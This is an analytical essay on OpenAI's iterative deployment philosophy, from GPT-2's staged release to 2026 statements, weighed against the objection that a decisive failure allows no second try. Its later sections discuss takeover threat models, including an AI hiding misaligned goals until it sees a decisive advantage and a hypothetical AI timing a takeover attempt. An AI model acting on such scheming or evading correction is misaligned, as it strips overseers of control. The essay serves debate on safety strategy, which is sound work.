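# Iterative deployment and the continuity assumption in OpenAI's 2025 safety philosophy

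## How OpenAI came to see AGI as a gradual development

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing a series of increasingly capable AI systems, observing each in use, and applying the lessons to the next. OpenAI makes it a central part of its approach to safety. Its March 2025 statement of principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*, argues that AI advances through a series of steadily more useful systems, so the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. Critics reply that the most important failures would first appear in systems able to prevent their own correction, and that nobody can rely on experience with weaker systems to prevent those failures.

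Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, even within OpenAI. In 2023 the company described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Its contract with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work and earns a profit of at least $100 billion (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, 2025). Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend and value.

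OpenAI presented its 2025 position as a change of mind and used an episode from 2019 to illustrate its earlier view. People later disputed whether it had described that episode correctly.

### The staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model. It was trained on the text of 8 million web pages to predict the next word, which allowed it to continue any passage a user gave it. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. It could stay coherent for a page or more, but OpenAI acknowledged that getting a good sample took a few tries and that the model sometimes described impossible events, such as fires under water.

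*Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI would withhold the full GPT-2 model, its training data and its training code. OpenAI instead released a technical paper and a model less than a tenth of the size for researchers. All its stated reasons concerned misuse: people could use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, or automate spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it might be wrong, acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

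Many researchers disliked the decision. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) recounts that some academics thought the warnings about misuse were exaggerated and others suspected a publicity stunt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that a respected laboratory's unilateral refusal to publish threatened the norm of open publication in a field where few could afford to train such models themselves. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), posted on the machine-learning site fast.ai the day after the announcement, set out a case for release, though its writer did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

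OpenAI first used the phrase "staged release" in May, when it published a second version of GPT-2, with 355 million parameters, and said it would release larger versions one at a time so that people could assess the effects after each. It also began sharing the two largest versions privately with outside researchers. Four institutions became partners. Cornell University studied how easily people fall for machine-written disinformation, a centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model, and groups at the universities of Oregon and Texas worked on bias and on detecting the model's output. In August, OpenAI released a version with 774 million parameters and said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It added that a partner's findings or malicious use of the August model could still change its plan to release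 the largest version. It released the full model in November, nine months after the announcement.

By then, respondents to a Cornell survey had given text from the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. Other results were more worrying. Middlebury researchers showed that further training could make GPT-2 generate white supremacist or jihadist propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used on its own. But nobody had found GPT-2 causing harm in practice. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, reported some discussion of misuse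 on public forums, mostly by people with little technical skill, and no sign that anyone had acted on it. They cautioned that monitoring forums would not reveal what a state or a sophisticated criminal group was doing.

### Deployment as policy, 2020 to 2024

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering its newer models through an API, an interface that lets outside developers send requests to a model on the company's servers. A company cannot recall a model once copies are public, but it can watch how customers use an API and shut off access. Two years later OpenAI reported that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have, in part because misuse often differed from what it had feared most. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) described a similarly iterative and empirical method of trying to align capable systems, seeing what works, and refining the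 techniques. The goal was an AI system aligned well enough to help solve the remaining alignment problems.

*Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) is the fullest early statement of the policy. It says that OpenAI wanted to deploy successively more powerful systems and gain experience with them, to reduce the number of situations in which humanity has one shot to get it right. OpenAI argued that gradual change would give people and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write regulation while the stakes were still fairly low. The company also said that it would act as if the risks of AGI were existential. It acknowledged that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift at some point, for instance by empowering malicious actors or accelerating an unsafe race, and said that it would then "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment".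 It did not specify a threshold for this change.

Later in 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work on the long-term risks of AI much more capable than people. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that current techniques depend on people's ability to supervise AI. Its main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. It said people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so these techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". Critics still quote this admission, for example in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, an essay in a single-author series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The admission is in tension with the policy of learning from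 each system in turn, because if the main technique stops working at some level of capability, success below that level may be weak evidence of what happens above it.

OpenAI dissolved the team after about a year, when Sutskever and Leike left in 2024. Leike said publicly that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Nolan, OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, and half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the company never provided it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, estimated that nearly half of the staff who had worked on long-term risks had left by August 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, who led a team on preparing OpenAI and the world for AGI, left that October after more than six years, complaining of growing limits on what he could publish.

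### The March 2025 document and its rewording

In the 2025 document, OpenAI says it used to expect AGI to arrive in a discontinuous moment, when systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now regards the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness".

The Decoder reported this as a significant revision, but OpenAI had already written in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* that the first AGI would be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". In 2023, OpenAI preferred a gradual transition to a sudden one and saw deployment as a way to bring it about, but did not assume it would happen. It thought that an AGI able to accelerate its own progress might cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and it expected the final stages to go fast even if the start was slow. The 2025 document contains no such warning. It presents gradual progress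 as a fact about how AI develops and bases the case for deployment on it.

The condition on deployment also changed. OpenAI still allows that a model's risks may one day be unacceptable even relative to its benefits, but says it will work to reduce those risks so that people can have the benefits. It might do this by testing in secure settings, limiting access to trusted users, or releasing tools the AI has developed instead of the AI itself. These restrictions are more specific than anything in the 2023 text, but OpenAI had earlier promised to change its plan, and the new text reads more like a promise to find a way to provide the benefits. OpenAI also says it believes greater intelligence can help with aligning superintelligence, though it grants that this is "not yet proven".

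GPT-2 comes in as the example of the old view. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who reviewed the document in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes a version of the passage that differs from the one now on OpenAI's site:

| Early wording | Present wording |
|---|---|
| practising for the AGI moment "leads to" treating today's systems with such caution | "safety lessons come from" treating them with such caution |
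| "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power" | "outsized caution relative to their apparent power" |
| "when we didn't release the model" | "when we initially didn't release the model" |

The last change corrects an error, since OpenAI did release GPT-2 in full within the year. The other two soften the judgement. "Outsized" implies a mistake less plainly than "disproportionate" did, and OpenAI now describes caution as a way of learning rather than only as a by-product of a mistaken picture. OpenAI kept the claim that GPT-2 belonged to the discontinuous view. The evidence for the early text is Mowshowitz's quotations, which look reliable because they also differ from the present page in a few unrelated places, as one would expect if OpenAI had revised the whole document. Nolan quoted the later wording on 7 March 2025, so OpenAI made the changes within days of publication.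 The page does not mention the revision.

### Brundage's criticism and the record

Brundage had been closely involved in the GPT-2 release, co-writing the announcement, the May update and the final report. He praised most of the 2025 document but accused OpenAI of rewriting the history of GPT-2 "in a concerning way". He wrote on X that the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI had put the model out in increments and shared lessons at each step. He added that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution, and that no part of this approach had rested on thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

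He worried more about the future, because the passage seemed to him to set a burden of proof under which concerns count as alarmist and the company should "just keep shipping" unless there is overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems, and said that if he were still at OpenAI, he would ask why the company had written the post this way and what it hoped to gain by disparaging caution so one-sidedly. Nolan reported that OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

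The public record from 2019 supports Brundage on the question of motive. The February announcement is about spam, fake news and impersonation, and contains no argument about AGI, sudden or otherwise. In 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances* (2019), an interview from the day of the announcement, Brundage himself dismissed the idea that AI would matter little until it suddenly mattered a great deal, and said that evidence was accumulating for "a more sort of gradual world". So he already held this position six years before the 2025 argument. This does not show what everyone else at OpenAI believed. The announcement had seven authors, and the company's leaders may well have expected AGI to arrive suddenly and seen GPT-2 in that light without writing it down.

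Some evidence supports OpenAI's narrower claim that GPT-2 was practice. VentureBeat reported that Greg Brockman, a co-founder, told a conference in 2019 that "you really need to have a dry run" and that it had been important to develop a norm for how not to share a model. The announcement also presented the decision as a case study for later, harder ones. So OpenAI was, to some extent deliberately, treating GPT-2 with more care than the model alone demanded. But practising early does not imply expecting a sudden leap, because someone who expects models to become dangerous gradually has just as much reason to do it.

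Brundage's "100% consistent" goes a little too far. In February 2019 OpenAI announced no sequence of releases and said only that it would discuss the matter again in six months. MIT Technology Review describes the May announcement as a change from withholding the model to releasing it in stages. Solaiman and colleagues wrote in November that OpenAI "chose a staged release process", starting with the small model in February, which makes the beginning sound more planned than it was. Brundage's description fits well from May onwards.

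It is harder to say whether the caution was excessive. No wave of GPT-2 propaganda followed, and Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, has since drawn a lesson closer to the company's. In remarks quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Clark warns that people are bad at foreseeing when risks will arrive, at what scale and with what effects, which is a problem for anyone who uses imagined future harms to justify policy now. Mowshowitz thinks this sort of judgement relies too much on hindsight. Nobody knew in February 2019 what the model would do in public, and the point of going step by step was to find out while it was still possible to stop, so the harmless outcome doesn't show that the precaution was unnecessary.

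OpenAI never states the rule about the burden of proof that Brundage objects to, and elsewhere in the document it says that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. Brundage inferred an attitude from one passage and presented it as an impression. The document gives him some support, since its only example of misjudged caution is one of excessive caution, and OpenAI mentions no release that it came to regret. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly told Nolan that OpenAI had not made the case that its new standards were better than the earlier ones. In 2019, the burden of proof had been on releasing a model. OpenAI held back the strongest model for nine months, released weaker versions first, and published the rest after it had looked for misuse and found little.

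## OpenAI's case for learning safety from deployment

The case for iterative deployment does not depend on who was right about GPT-2. OpenAI states it in a few sentences of the March 2025 document and concludes that, if progress is continuous, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". Written out in steps, with the gaps filled in as favourably as possible, the argument has five premises:

1. Capability grows in steps. Each system is somewhat more useful than the last, and no single one takes the world from toy problems to transformation.
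2. Each system resembles the next closely enough that most of what people learn about one still holds for its successor.
3. Real use shows failures that theory and laboratory tests miss, because users put a model into situations its developers did not think of.
4. Those failures are small enough to repair. People notice them, survive them, and can still change or withdraw the system.
5. The repairs inform the next system, which starts out safer than it otherwise would and then shows failures of its own.

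Someone who accepts all five should see a long delay before release as a risk in itself. A developer that released only its last and most powerful model would have no earlier experience with real users and no practice in repairing a deployed system.

### What OpenAI asserts and what it leaves implicit

OpenAI says that capability grows in steps, and that this helps safety because the world encounters better capabilities a little at a time. It does not assume that theory alone can predict every alignment problem, and it says developers must test systems in the world as well as in the laboratory. It says the lessons from this testing guide its research on the next generation of safeguards.

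OpenAI's case deals less with whether each system resembles the one before it. Two systems can be similarly useful but differ a good deal in how their developers trained them and how they behave. The series that OpenAI describes as continuous already included a shift to what the company called the new paradigm of chain-of-thought models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI wanted to learn how to make these models safe by studying their use.

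OpenAI's argument depends on early failures being small enough to repair, but OpenAI never states this assumption. It does say that the more power an AI has, the bigger the potential consequences, which suggests that weaker systems fail in smaller ways. It sorts failures into human misuse, misaligned AI and disruption of society, and says that the risks in each group range from harm to one person to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". It does not argue that the small failures will come first or that they will resemble the large ones. OpenAI also promises to stack safeguards so that all of them would have to fail before an accident happened, which makes failures less likely but no easier to undo.

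Mowshowitz reads the document similarly. He says its one explicit core assumption is that there will be no abrupt changes, and he finds two implicit ones. The first is that AI will remain a "mere tool" that people direct, and the second is that property, basic rights and the economic role of humans will survive largely intact. The tool assumption matters for repair because a tool doesn't resist being fixed. Mowshowitz accepts that developers could in theory keep a very capable AI as a mere tool, but he expects competition to push them to give it more autonomy, because requiring human approval for every step slows the work down.

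### Time to adapt and early benefits

OpenAI also argues that iterative deployment gives society time to adapt to AI and lets people benefit from it. Both reasons could hold even if no lesson about alignment carried over from one model to the next.

Adaptation happens in people and institutions. A bank that has learned not to trust a familiar voice on the telephone keeps that lesson when the next model arrives, even if the developer trained that model differently. People and institutions do need enough time between systems to adapt. A model's benefits, such as helping people with their work, are a reason to deploy it and can outweigh some risk, but they are no evidence that its successor will be safe.

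The three reasons also don't always apply together. A company can learn a lot about alignment from a model that only its own staff use, while the public neither adapts to the model nor benefits from it. OpenAI tends not to separate the reasons, partly because it defines safety as "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones". Under that definition, withholding a useful model reduces safety as well as depriving users, even if nobody would learn anything from its release.

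OpenAI calls the release of ChatGPT a Rorschach test because people who expected continuous progress saw a chance to learn, while those who expected a sudden jump saw a setback. Mowshowitz replies that the release's main effects had little to do with that question. ChatGPT set off a rush of use, interest and spending, gave OpenAI far more capital, and helped turn it into a product company. If a release speeds up the whole industry, it uses up some of the time for adaptation that it was supposed to provide, whether or not progress is continuous.

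### The document's own qualifications

OpenAI says it is cautious about assuming "alignment by default", the idea that current training methods will produce well-aligned systems without special effort. Its most important qualification is that insights from earlier models, or from different training methods, are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. This is weaker than the headline claim that learning from the current system is *the* way to make the next one safe. If the lessons are not definitive, a developer needs other grounds for thinking that the next system is safe enough to release. OpenAI offers some, including tests before deployment and its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it requires. But someone who expected a sudden break between systems could accept those grounds too.

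OpenAI's allowance for restricted release also weakens the argument. Once a model is too dangerous for the general public, the company can learn about it only from a few trusted users or from secure test settings, which resemble the laboratory experiments that OpenAI considers insufficient on their own. Iterative deployment therefore yields the least information about these models, where OpenAI would most want it. A small group of users can still discover a lot, as OpenAI's own staff did in 2026, but they won't encounter the variety of situations that the public would create.

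To align AI that exceeds the people supervising it, OpenAI says, developers need methods that improve as AI becomes more intelligent. In two early results it cites, critiques written by AI helped people notice flaws in a model's work, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 could use its reasoning to improve its own alignment. OpenAI grants that this is unproven for superintelligence and expects to gather the evidence as it builds more capable systems. This plan relies on continuity again, because OpenAI would find out whether a method works at the next level of capability by building systems at that level. That is reasonable only as long as OpenAI can recover if the method fails.

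A smaller claim survives and is much easier to defend. Deployment provides evidence that developers can't get in any other way, and it would be foolish to forgo that evidence while mistakes do little harm. The document doesn't explain how to recognise when that is no longer true. OpenAI says it is open to being wrong about how progress will unfold, but it doesn't name any observation that would persuade it that it was wrong.

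### Barak's defence of the continuous view

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, supplied much of the missing argument later in 2025. His *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) responds to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. They argue that developers must align AI before it can kill everyone, and that the alignment must then hold under conditions nobody could test. Barak wrote quickly and spoke only for himself, but he pointed readers to OpenAI's document for a high-level version of his view.

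His main complaint is that the book is "binary". It treats AI as either too weak to matter or too strong to control, while capabilities have so far grown continuously, if exponentially. He also doubts that AI will pass human level at a single moment, because its skills are uneven and will cross that line at different times. Barak's *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) had already suggested that people may recognise AGI only in retrospect, as economists do with recessions. Meanwhile, people will have AI's help, so their defences and their research on controlling AI should improve too.

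The main argument for iterative deployment is that developers learn from repeated experience with working systems. Barak imagines a series of increasingly capable models that people deploy in more settings and trust with longer tasks. At each stage, developers would need to apply the lessons from all the models so far to the next one, rather than go straight from stopping a chatbot giving out a drug recipe to stopping an AI taking over the world. In computer security, for example, he would expect AI to match a top expert, later a top team of hackers, and later still the best a state can do, with real gaps between those points.

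This also gives Barak a reason to expect repairable failures. If models developed a tendency to act covertly for their own ends, he thinks it would most likely grow or shrink gradually between generations and do visible harm well before any AI could take over. He considers it far less likely that people would see no sign of it before a catastrophe. For that to happen, a model would have to care only about taking over, identify with models that do not yet exist, and wait for them to act. It would also have to hide its intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. Many copies would be running, from several companies, and any of them might reveal the tendency.

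Barak's argument is the best available support for OpenAI's unstated premise. He argues that a patient, well-hidden AI is unlikely, though not impossible, because it requires several unlikely things at once. Yudkowsky replies that even if AI development moves gradually towards the point where failure kills the observer, lessons learned before that point must still hold after it.

Barak does not assume that people will learn from having "more than one chance". He thinks current alignment methods will not scale and that researchers need new ones. If things go badly, he expects that people will have "had many shots and missed them all", perhaps because they explained each failure away. He believes technical alignment is solvable, but he does not base this belief on having repeated chances. He states it in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), on his blog Windows on Theory, and says he will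 not defend it there.

The defence works only if future systems are scaled-up versions of present ones. If superintelligence needs completely different methods, Barak says, people should expect it to take longer and worry less about current development. This overlooks the possibility that a new method arrives soon and builds on today's models. When a reader raised that possibility, Barak called it an anti-empirical stance, since no evidence about current systems could count against it. His complaint is fair, but a possibility that is hard to test can still be worth guarding against.

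The other condition is that models reach the public. In an exchange with former OpenAI researcher Kokotajlo, Barak agreed that a world with no competition and only internal deployment would be risky. He expected several companies to keep releasing models quickly, with modest differences between one model and the next.

### Self-improvement without a decisive event

Barak thinks recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their more capable successors, is the only story that could be true of a singularity, the point at which AI progress outruns human understanding. But he does not see it as a single event either. Researchers already use AI coding tools to work faster, the tools will get better, and the industry may need that help just to maintain its current rate of progress.

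Barak also gives a condition for a runaway process: training each more intelligent successor must take only a fixed fraction *c* of the computing operations needed to train its predecessor, where *c* is less than 1. If *c* is 1/2 and the first training run takes eight months, the next takes four months and the one after that takes two. The total time converges, as Barak points out, but over months rather than split seconds. He saw little sign in 2025 that AI was heading this way. Getting more computation from the same power requires new chips and data centres, which take time to build. Even major ideas such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, helped mostly by making fuller use of existing hardware.

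The example supports his claim that no single step is decisive, but it also shows that progress can be continuous and still too fast for iterative deployment. The fifth run takes only two weeks, and the whole infinite series adds up to sixteen months. People need time to use a model, notice what goes wrong and fix it, so after a few rounds the next system would be ready before they had learned much from the current one.

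### "The Gentle Singularity" and two possible futures

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also described AI progress as continuous in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. He wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that it felt much less strange than it should. He argued that exponential progress looks vertical when you look forward and flat when you look back, "but it's one smooth curve". He called the use of AI in AI research a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement and expected progress to keep accelerating.

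Progress can follow a smooth curve and still bring large changes between models. If progress accelerates while a company releases models at regular intervals, the difference between successive models grows. Altman's reassurance is mostly about how the change will feel to people living through it, which bears on whether society can adapt, but much less on whether lessons from one model will apply to the next.

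Altman also departed from the order in the March document, suggesting that the best path might be to solve the alignment problem first, to the point of a robust guarantee, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. The two texts are compatible if developers do all the necessary learning on systems short of superintelligence, but he didn't say how they would know that they had finished. His warning that a small misalignment can do great harm when multiplied by hundreds of millions of users also complicates the idea that early failures are small. His example of misaligned AI, the social media feed that keeps people scrolling against their own long-term wishes, fits the argument for learning from deployment poorly, because by his account the feeds still do this, years after the problem became visible.

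OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) describes two views of the future. In one, AI is a "normal technology" that will spread like the printing press or the internet, so people will have time to adapt and governments can rely on ordinary policy. In the other, superintelligence develops and spreads at a speed humanity has never seen. OpenAI did not choose between them. It wanted AI of roughly current ability to spread everywhere with little new regulation, but said that in the faster future society might not be able to adapt in the usual way, and governments would have to coordinate closely on matters such as self-improving AI.

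This matters for iterative deployment because one of its main benefits is time to adapt, and OpenAI was now describing a future in which that benefit might largely disappear. OpenAI also said the whole field might need to slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement, and that "obviously" nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to robustly align and control them. Under this rule deployment would now wait for alignment, but the rule does not mention training such a system or using it inside the company. OpenAI repeated the passage in *Hello World*, the opening post of its alignment research blog, where it named AI capable of recursive self-improvement as a particular focus of its work.

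OpenAI's own forecast of AI progress was too gradual. The company expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, but by May 2026 one of its internal models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

### The 2026 statement of principles

CIOL's *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Altman was still defending gradual release at a summit in New Delhi that February, saying that it had worked "surprisingly well so far". In April, his new statement of principles for the company, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), again called iterative deployment one of the most important things OpenAI had worked out, but described its purpose differently.

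In March 2025 the first purpose of iterative deployment was to learn how to make the next system safe. *Our principles* puts the strategy under resilience, beside defences against engineered pathogens and the use of AI to secure critical software. Altman writes that society must understand and absorb each level of capability, which takes time. He adds that OpenAI does not intend this to be its only safety strategy, because it must also make safe systems and work on technical alignment. This position is more modest and sounder than the March one, because it rests mainly on the argument about adaptation, which doesn't require one model to resemble the next, and treats alignment as a problem that deployment alone will not solve. Altman still mentions learning from how systems interact with the world, but in the same passage he expects their emergent behaviour to become increasingly difficult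 to predict.

Altman also expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious alignment or safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". The March document had discussed ways to provide a risky model's benefits, but OpenAI now accepted that the work itself might have to wait, though it set no threshold for this. On ordinary releases, Altman promised to err on the side of caution under uncertainty and relax constraints as evidence came in, which is close to the burden of proof that Brundage had feared OpenAI was abandoning. He still called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced, but he credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, whereas the 2025 text had used it to illustrate the opposite approach.

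TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course-correct* found the statement contradictory because putting AI into everyone's hands usually means releasing it faster, while safety implies restraint. Altman partly anticipated this objection, saying OpenAI might sometimes have to trade some of its users' freedom for resilience.

### Learning before release

By the summer, OpenAI was applying the idea to models that the public could not use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the training, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new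 safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

It is a good example of the five premises working together. It also shows that learning does not require a public release, so the argument for learning from use is no longer, by itself, an argument for shipping products. OpenAI cautioned that the failures that tests miss may have greater consequences as models take on longer tasks.

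In September, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, Altman said that the industry's older safety frameworks had concentrated on deploying finished models and that the focus now had to move to developing them safely. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The goal is a full safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI said it could not yet make these as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". The 2025 document expresses no doubt this strong about whether systems resemble one another. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass one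 safety review before moving from research to staff use and another before release.

The company's leaders had also changed their tone. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* quotes Altman as saying that it would be "very bad" if the world and AI companies treated the next four years like the last four. Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that at the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman asked AI labs to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up. They still picture progress as a series of steps, but the safeguards now have to be ready before anyone has had a chance to learn from using the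 new system.

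## The objection that the decisive failure leaves no second try

Yudkowsky and Soares have long held that the safeguards for the most dangerous systems must work before anyone can learn from using those systems. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the problem as a gap between "before" and "after". *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, quotes the central passage. Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone and not capable enough to resist attempts to change its goals. After it, the AI must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work the first time after it. A failure at that point is irrecoverable because people can no longer correct the system or undo the harm.

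*A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page in the book's online supplement, extends the argument to groups of AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares argue there that having several superintelligences police one another, as some people hope to do, would also face its first real test only once failure was fatal.

They don't think alignment is impossible. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect catastrophe, Yudkowsky wrote that people would solve it within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries. He also sets a low standard for success, saying he would accept a sufficiently useful AGI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He worries about the "first critical try", a phrase the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has since analysed in detail. Yudkowsky grants that developers can gather many kinds of information from weaker systems, but they can't correct a mistake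 that kills them.

The name "one try" is slightly misleading, because a company that aligned its first dangerous system would have to succeed again with the next, and its competitors would have to succeed too. One reader of Barak's post about the book described the situation better, as a repeated game that people can lose only once. If ten such systems each had an independent 5% risk of irrecoverable failure, the chance of surviving all ten would be about 60% (0.95^10).

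### Space probes and a ladder in the dark

The book compares superintelligence to a space probe because both have to work in conditions that engineers can't fully reproduce beforehand, such as a landing on Mars. After launch, engineers can adjust very little on a probe. Adler mentions the Mars Polar Lander, which seems to have crashed because its designers didn't perfectly anticipate what it would encounter. In his account, AI is harder in two ways. A space agency that loses a lander can pay for another one, and rocket engineers have precise theories, whereas AI companies have what the book calls folk theories about when a system will behave well.

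Barak complains in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* that the book discusses accidents with reactors and spacecraft but never the reactors that worked or the spacecraft that came back. This is a fair point about the odds, because nobody can use a list of disasters to work out how often first attempts fail. The supplement grants that engineers occasionally get it right the first time, when they have robust tools and strong predictive theories. So the comparison supports the fairly modest conclusion that the less engineers can test, the better their theory needs to be. AI developers have poor theory, and although they can test a great deal, they can't test the case Yudkowsky and Soares fear most.

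The ladder analogy, which Transformer's *Book Review* quotes, illustrates a different difficulty: nobody knows where the danger begins. AI companies are climbing a ladder in the dark, and each rung pays five times as much as the one below, from $10 billion to $50 billion, $250 billion and then $1.25 trillion. If anyone reaches the top rung, the ladder explodes and kills everyone, but nobody can tell which rung is the top one. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are not at all sure that the next rung is fatal, but they argue that companies that keep climbing while they are unsure will eventually reach the fatal rung.

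The ladder's rewards grow at a constant rate, so the analogy doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capability. But it assumes that a climber on one rung learns nothing about the danger of the next, which is just as contentious. Barak thinks experience with AI so far contradicts this assumption, and he expects accidents to get worse as AI becomes more capable. Worsening accidents would give developers a reason to stop.

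### Which versions need a jump in capability

The objection consists of several arguments, most of which work even if capabilities grow smoothly, although people often treat it as a forecast of sudden progress.

The argument from a sudden jump needs a discontinuity in capability. If AI systems improved themselves from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days, people would have almost no time to learn from the systems in between. *AGI Ruin* calls fast gains likely and adds that they may simultaneously break many of the conditions that alignment relied on. Yudkowsky cites human history as evidence. By his account, evolution selected for reproductive success, and people's behaviour stayed roughly in line with it for most of humanity's rise, until technology, including contraception, broke the connection within a short time.

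Clara Collier, who reviewed the book in Asterisk magazine, thought the whole case rested on an explosion of this kind. She argued that people will have more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it is relatively fast. The alignment researcher Max Harms disagrees in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He thinks an intelligence explosion is at least somewhat likely but that the argument doesn't need one, and he points out that the authors deliberately wrote their fictional scenario around AIs that can't improve themselves much. The scenario probably still misled people. Its AI, Sable, develops goals of its own while working on hard mathematical problems in a 16-hour run on 200,000 chips. Barak reads this as a sudden awakening, and he doubts that such a small addition to a model's training could make it misaligned.

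Capability can also grow smoothly past the point where failures become irrecoverable, so this version of the objection doesn't depend on a sudden jump. Adler mentions nuclear reactors, which illustrate this. Each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, and the multiplication factor is the average number of these that go on to split another atom. With a factor of 0.99, about 0.004% of the neutrons remain after a thousand generations. With a factor of 1.01, there are about 21,000 times as many as at the start. A small, smooth change in the factor can therefore turn a reaction that dies out into one that runs away. Physicists know that the critical value is exactly 1, but nobody knows the equivalent for AI.

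Harms compares the situation to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted too late for more than one attempt at deflecting it. Everything engineers already know about spacecraft would help. He thinks earlier alignment work is relevant in the same way, but insufficient. A weaker AI that tried to take over and failed might teach people something useful, but it wouldn't give them experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

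An AI might also behave differently once it sees a real chance of taking control, however gradually that chance arose. The supplement gives the example of someone who tests whether a co-worker, Bob, would make a safe dictator of the country by first making him the mock dictator of a town. The test isn't very good, because the townspeople are watching Bob and can still beat him up, whereas a real dictator could order the army to intimidate parliament. The problem is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which people tested a system and those in which it later acts. Harms adds a version that requires no cunning, in which a weak AI never thinks about taking over because such thoughts don't help it get what it wants.

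Developers could try to fool a weaker AI into believing that it had a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which it could disempower humanity, and train it not to use that advantage. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that falls for fake options differs from one that has built an escape route and understands it in detail. According to *AGI Ruin*, researchers running such experiments would have to foresee the problems that will appear later, reproduce them early, and find solutions that still work on the real ones. These conditions are hard to meet, though even partial success would be useful. OpenAI's document proposes similar work, testing models in secure environments for behaviour that nobody can yet observe in the real world.

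The argument from incentives depends on a fairly abrupt change in an AI's behaviour, but not on an abrupt change in its capability. One reader of Barak's post illustrated this with a made-up example. In it, an AI's estimate of its chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and the AI will act once the estimate reaches 23%. Its developers see nothing wrong for 22 days, and on day 23 it attempts the takeover. If they could trick it into overestimating its chance by five percentage points, it would act on day 18 instead, when its actual chance of success would be 18%.

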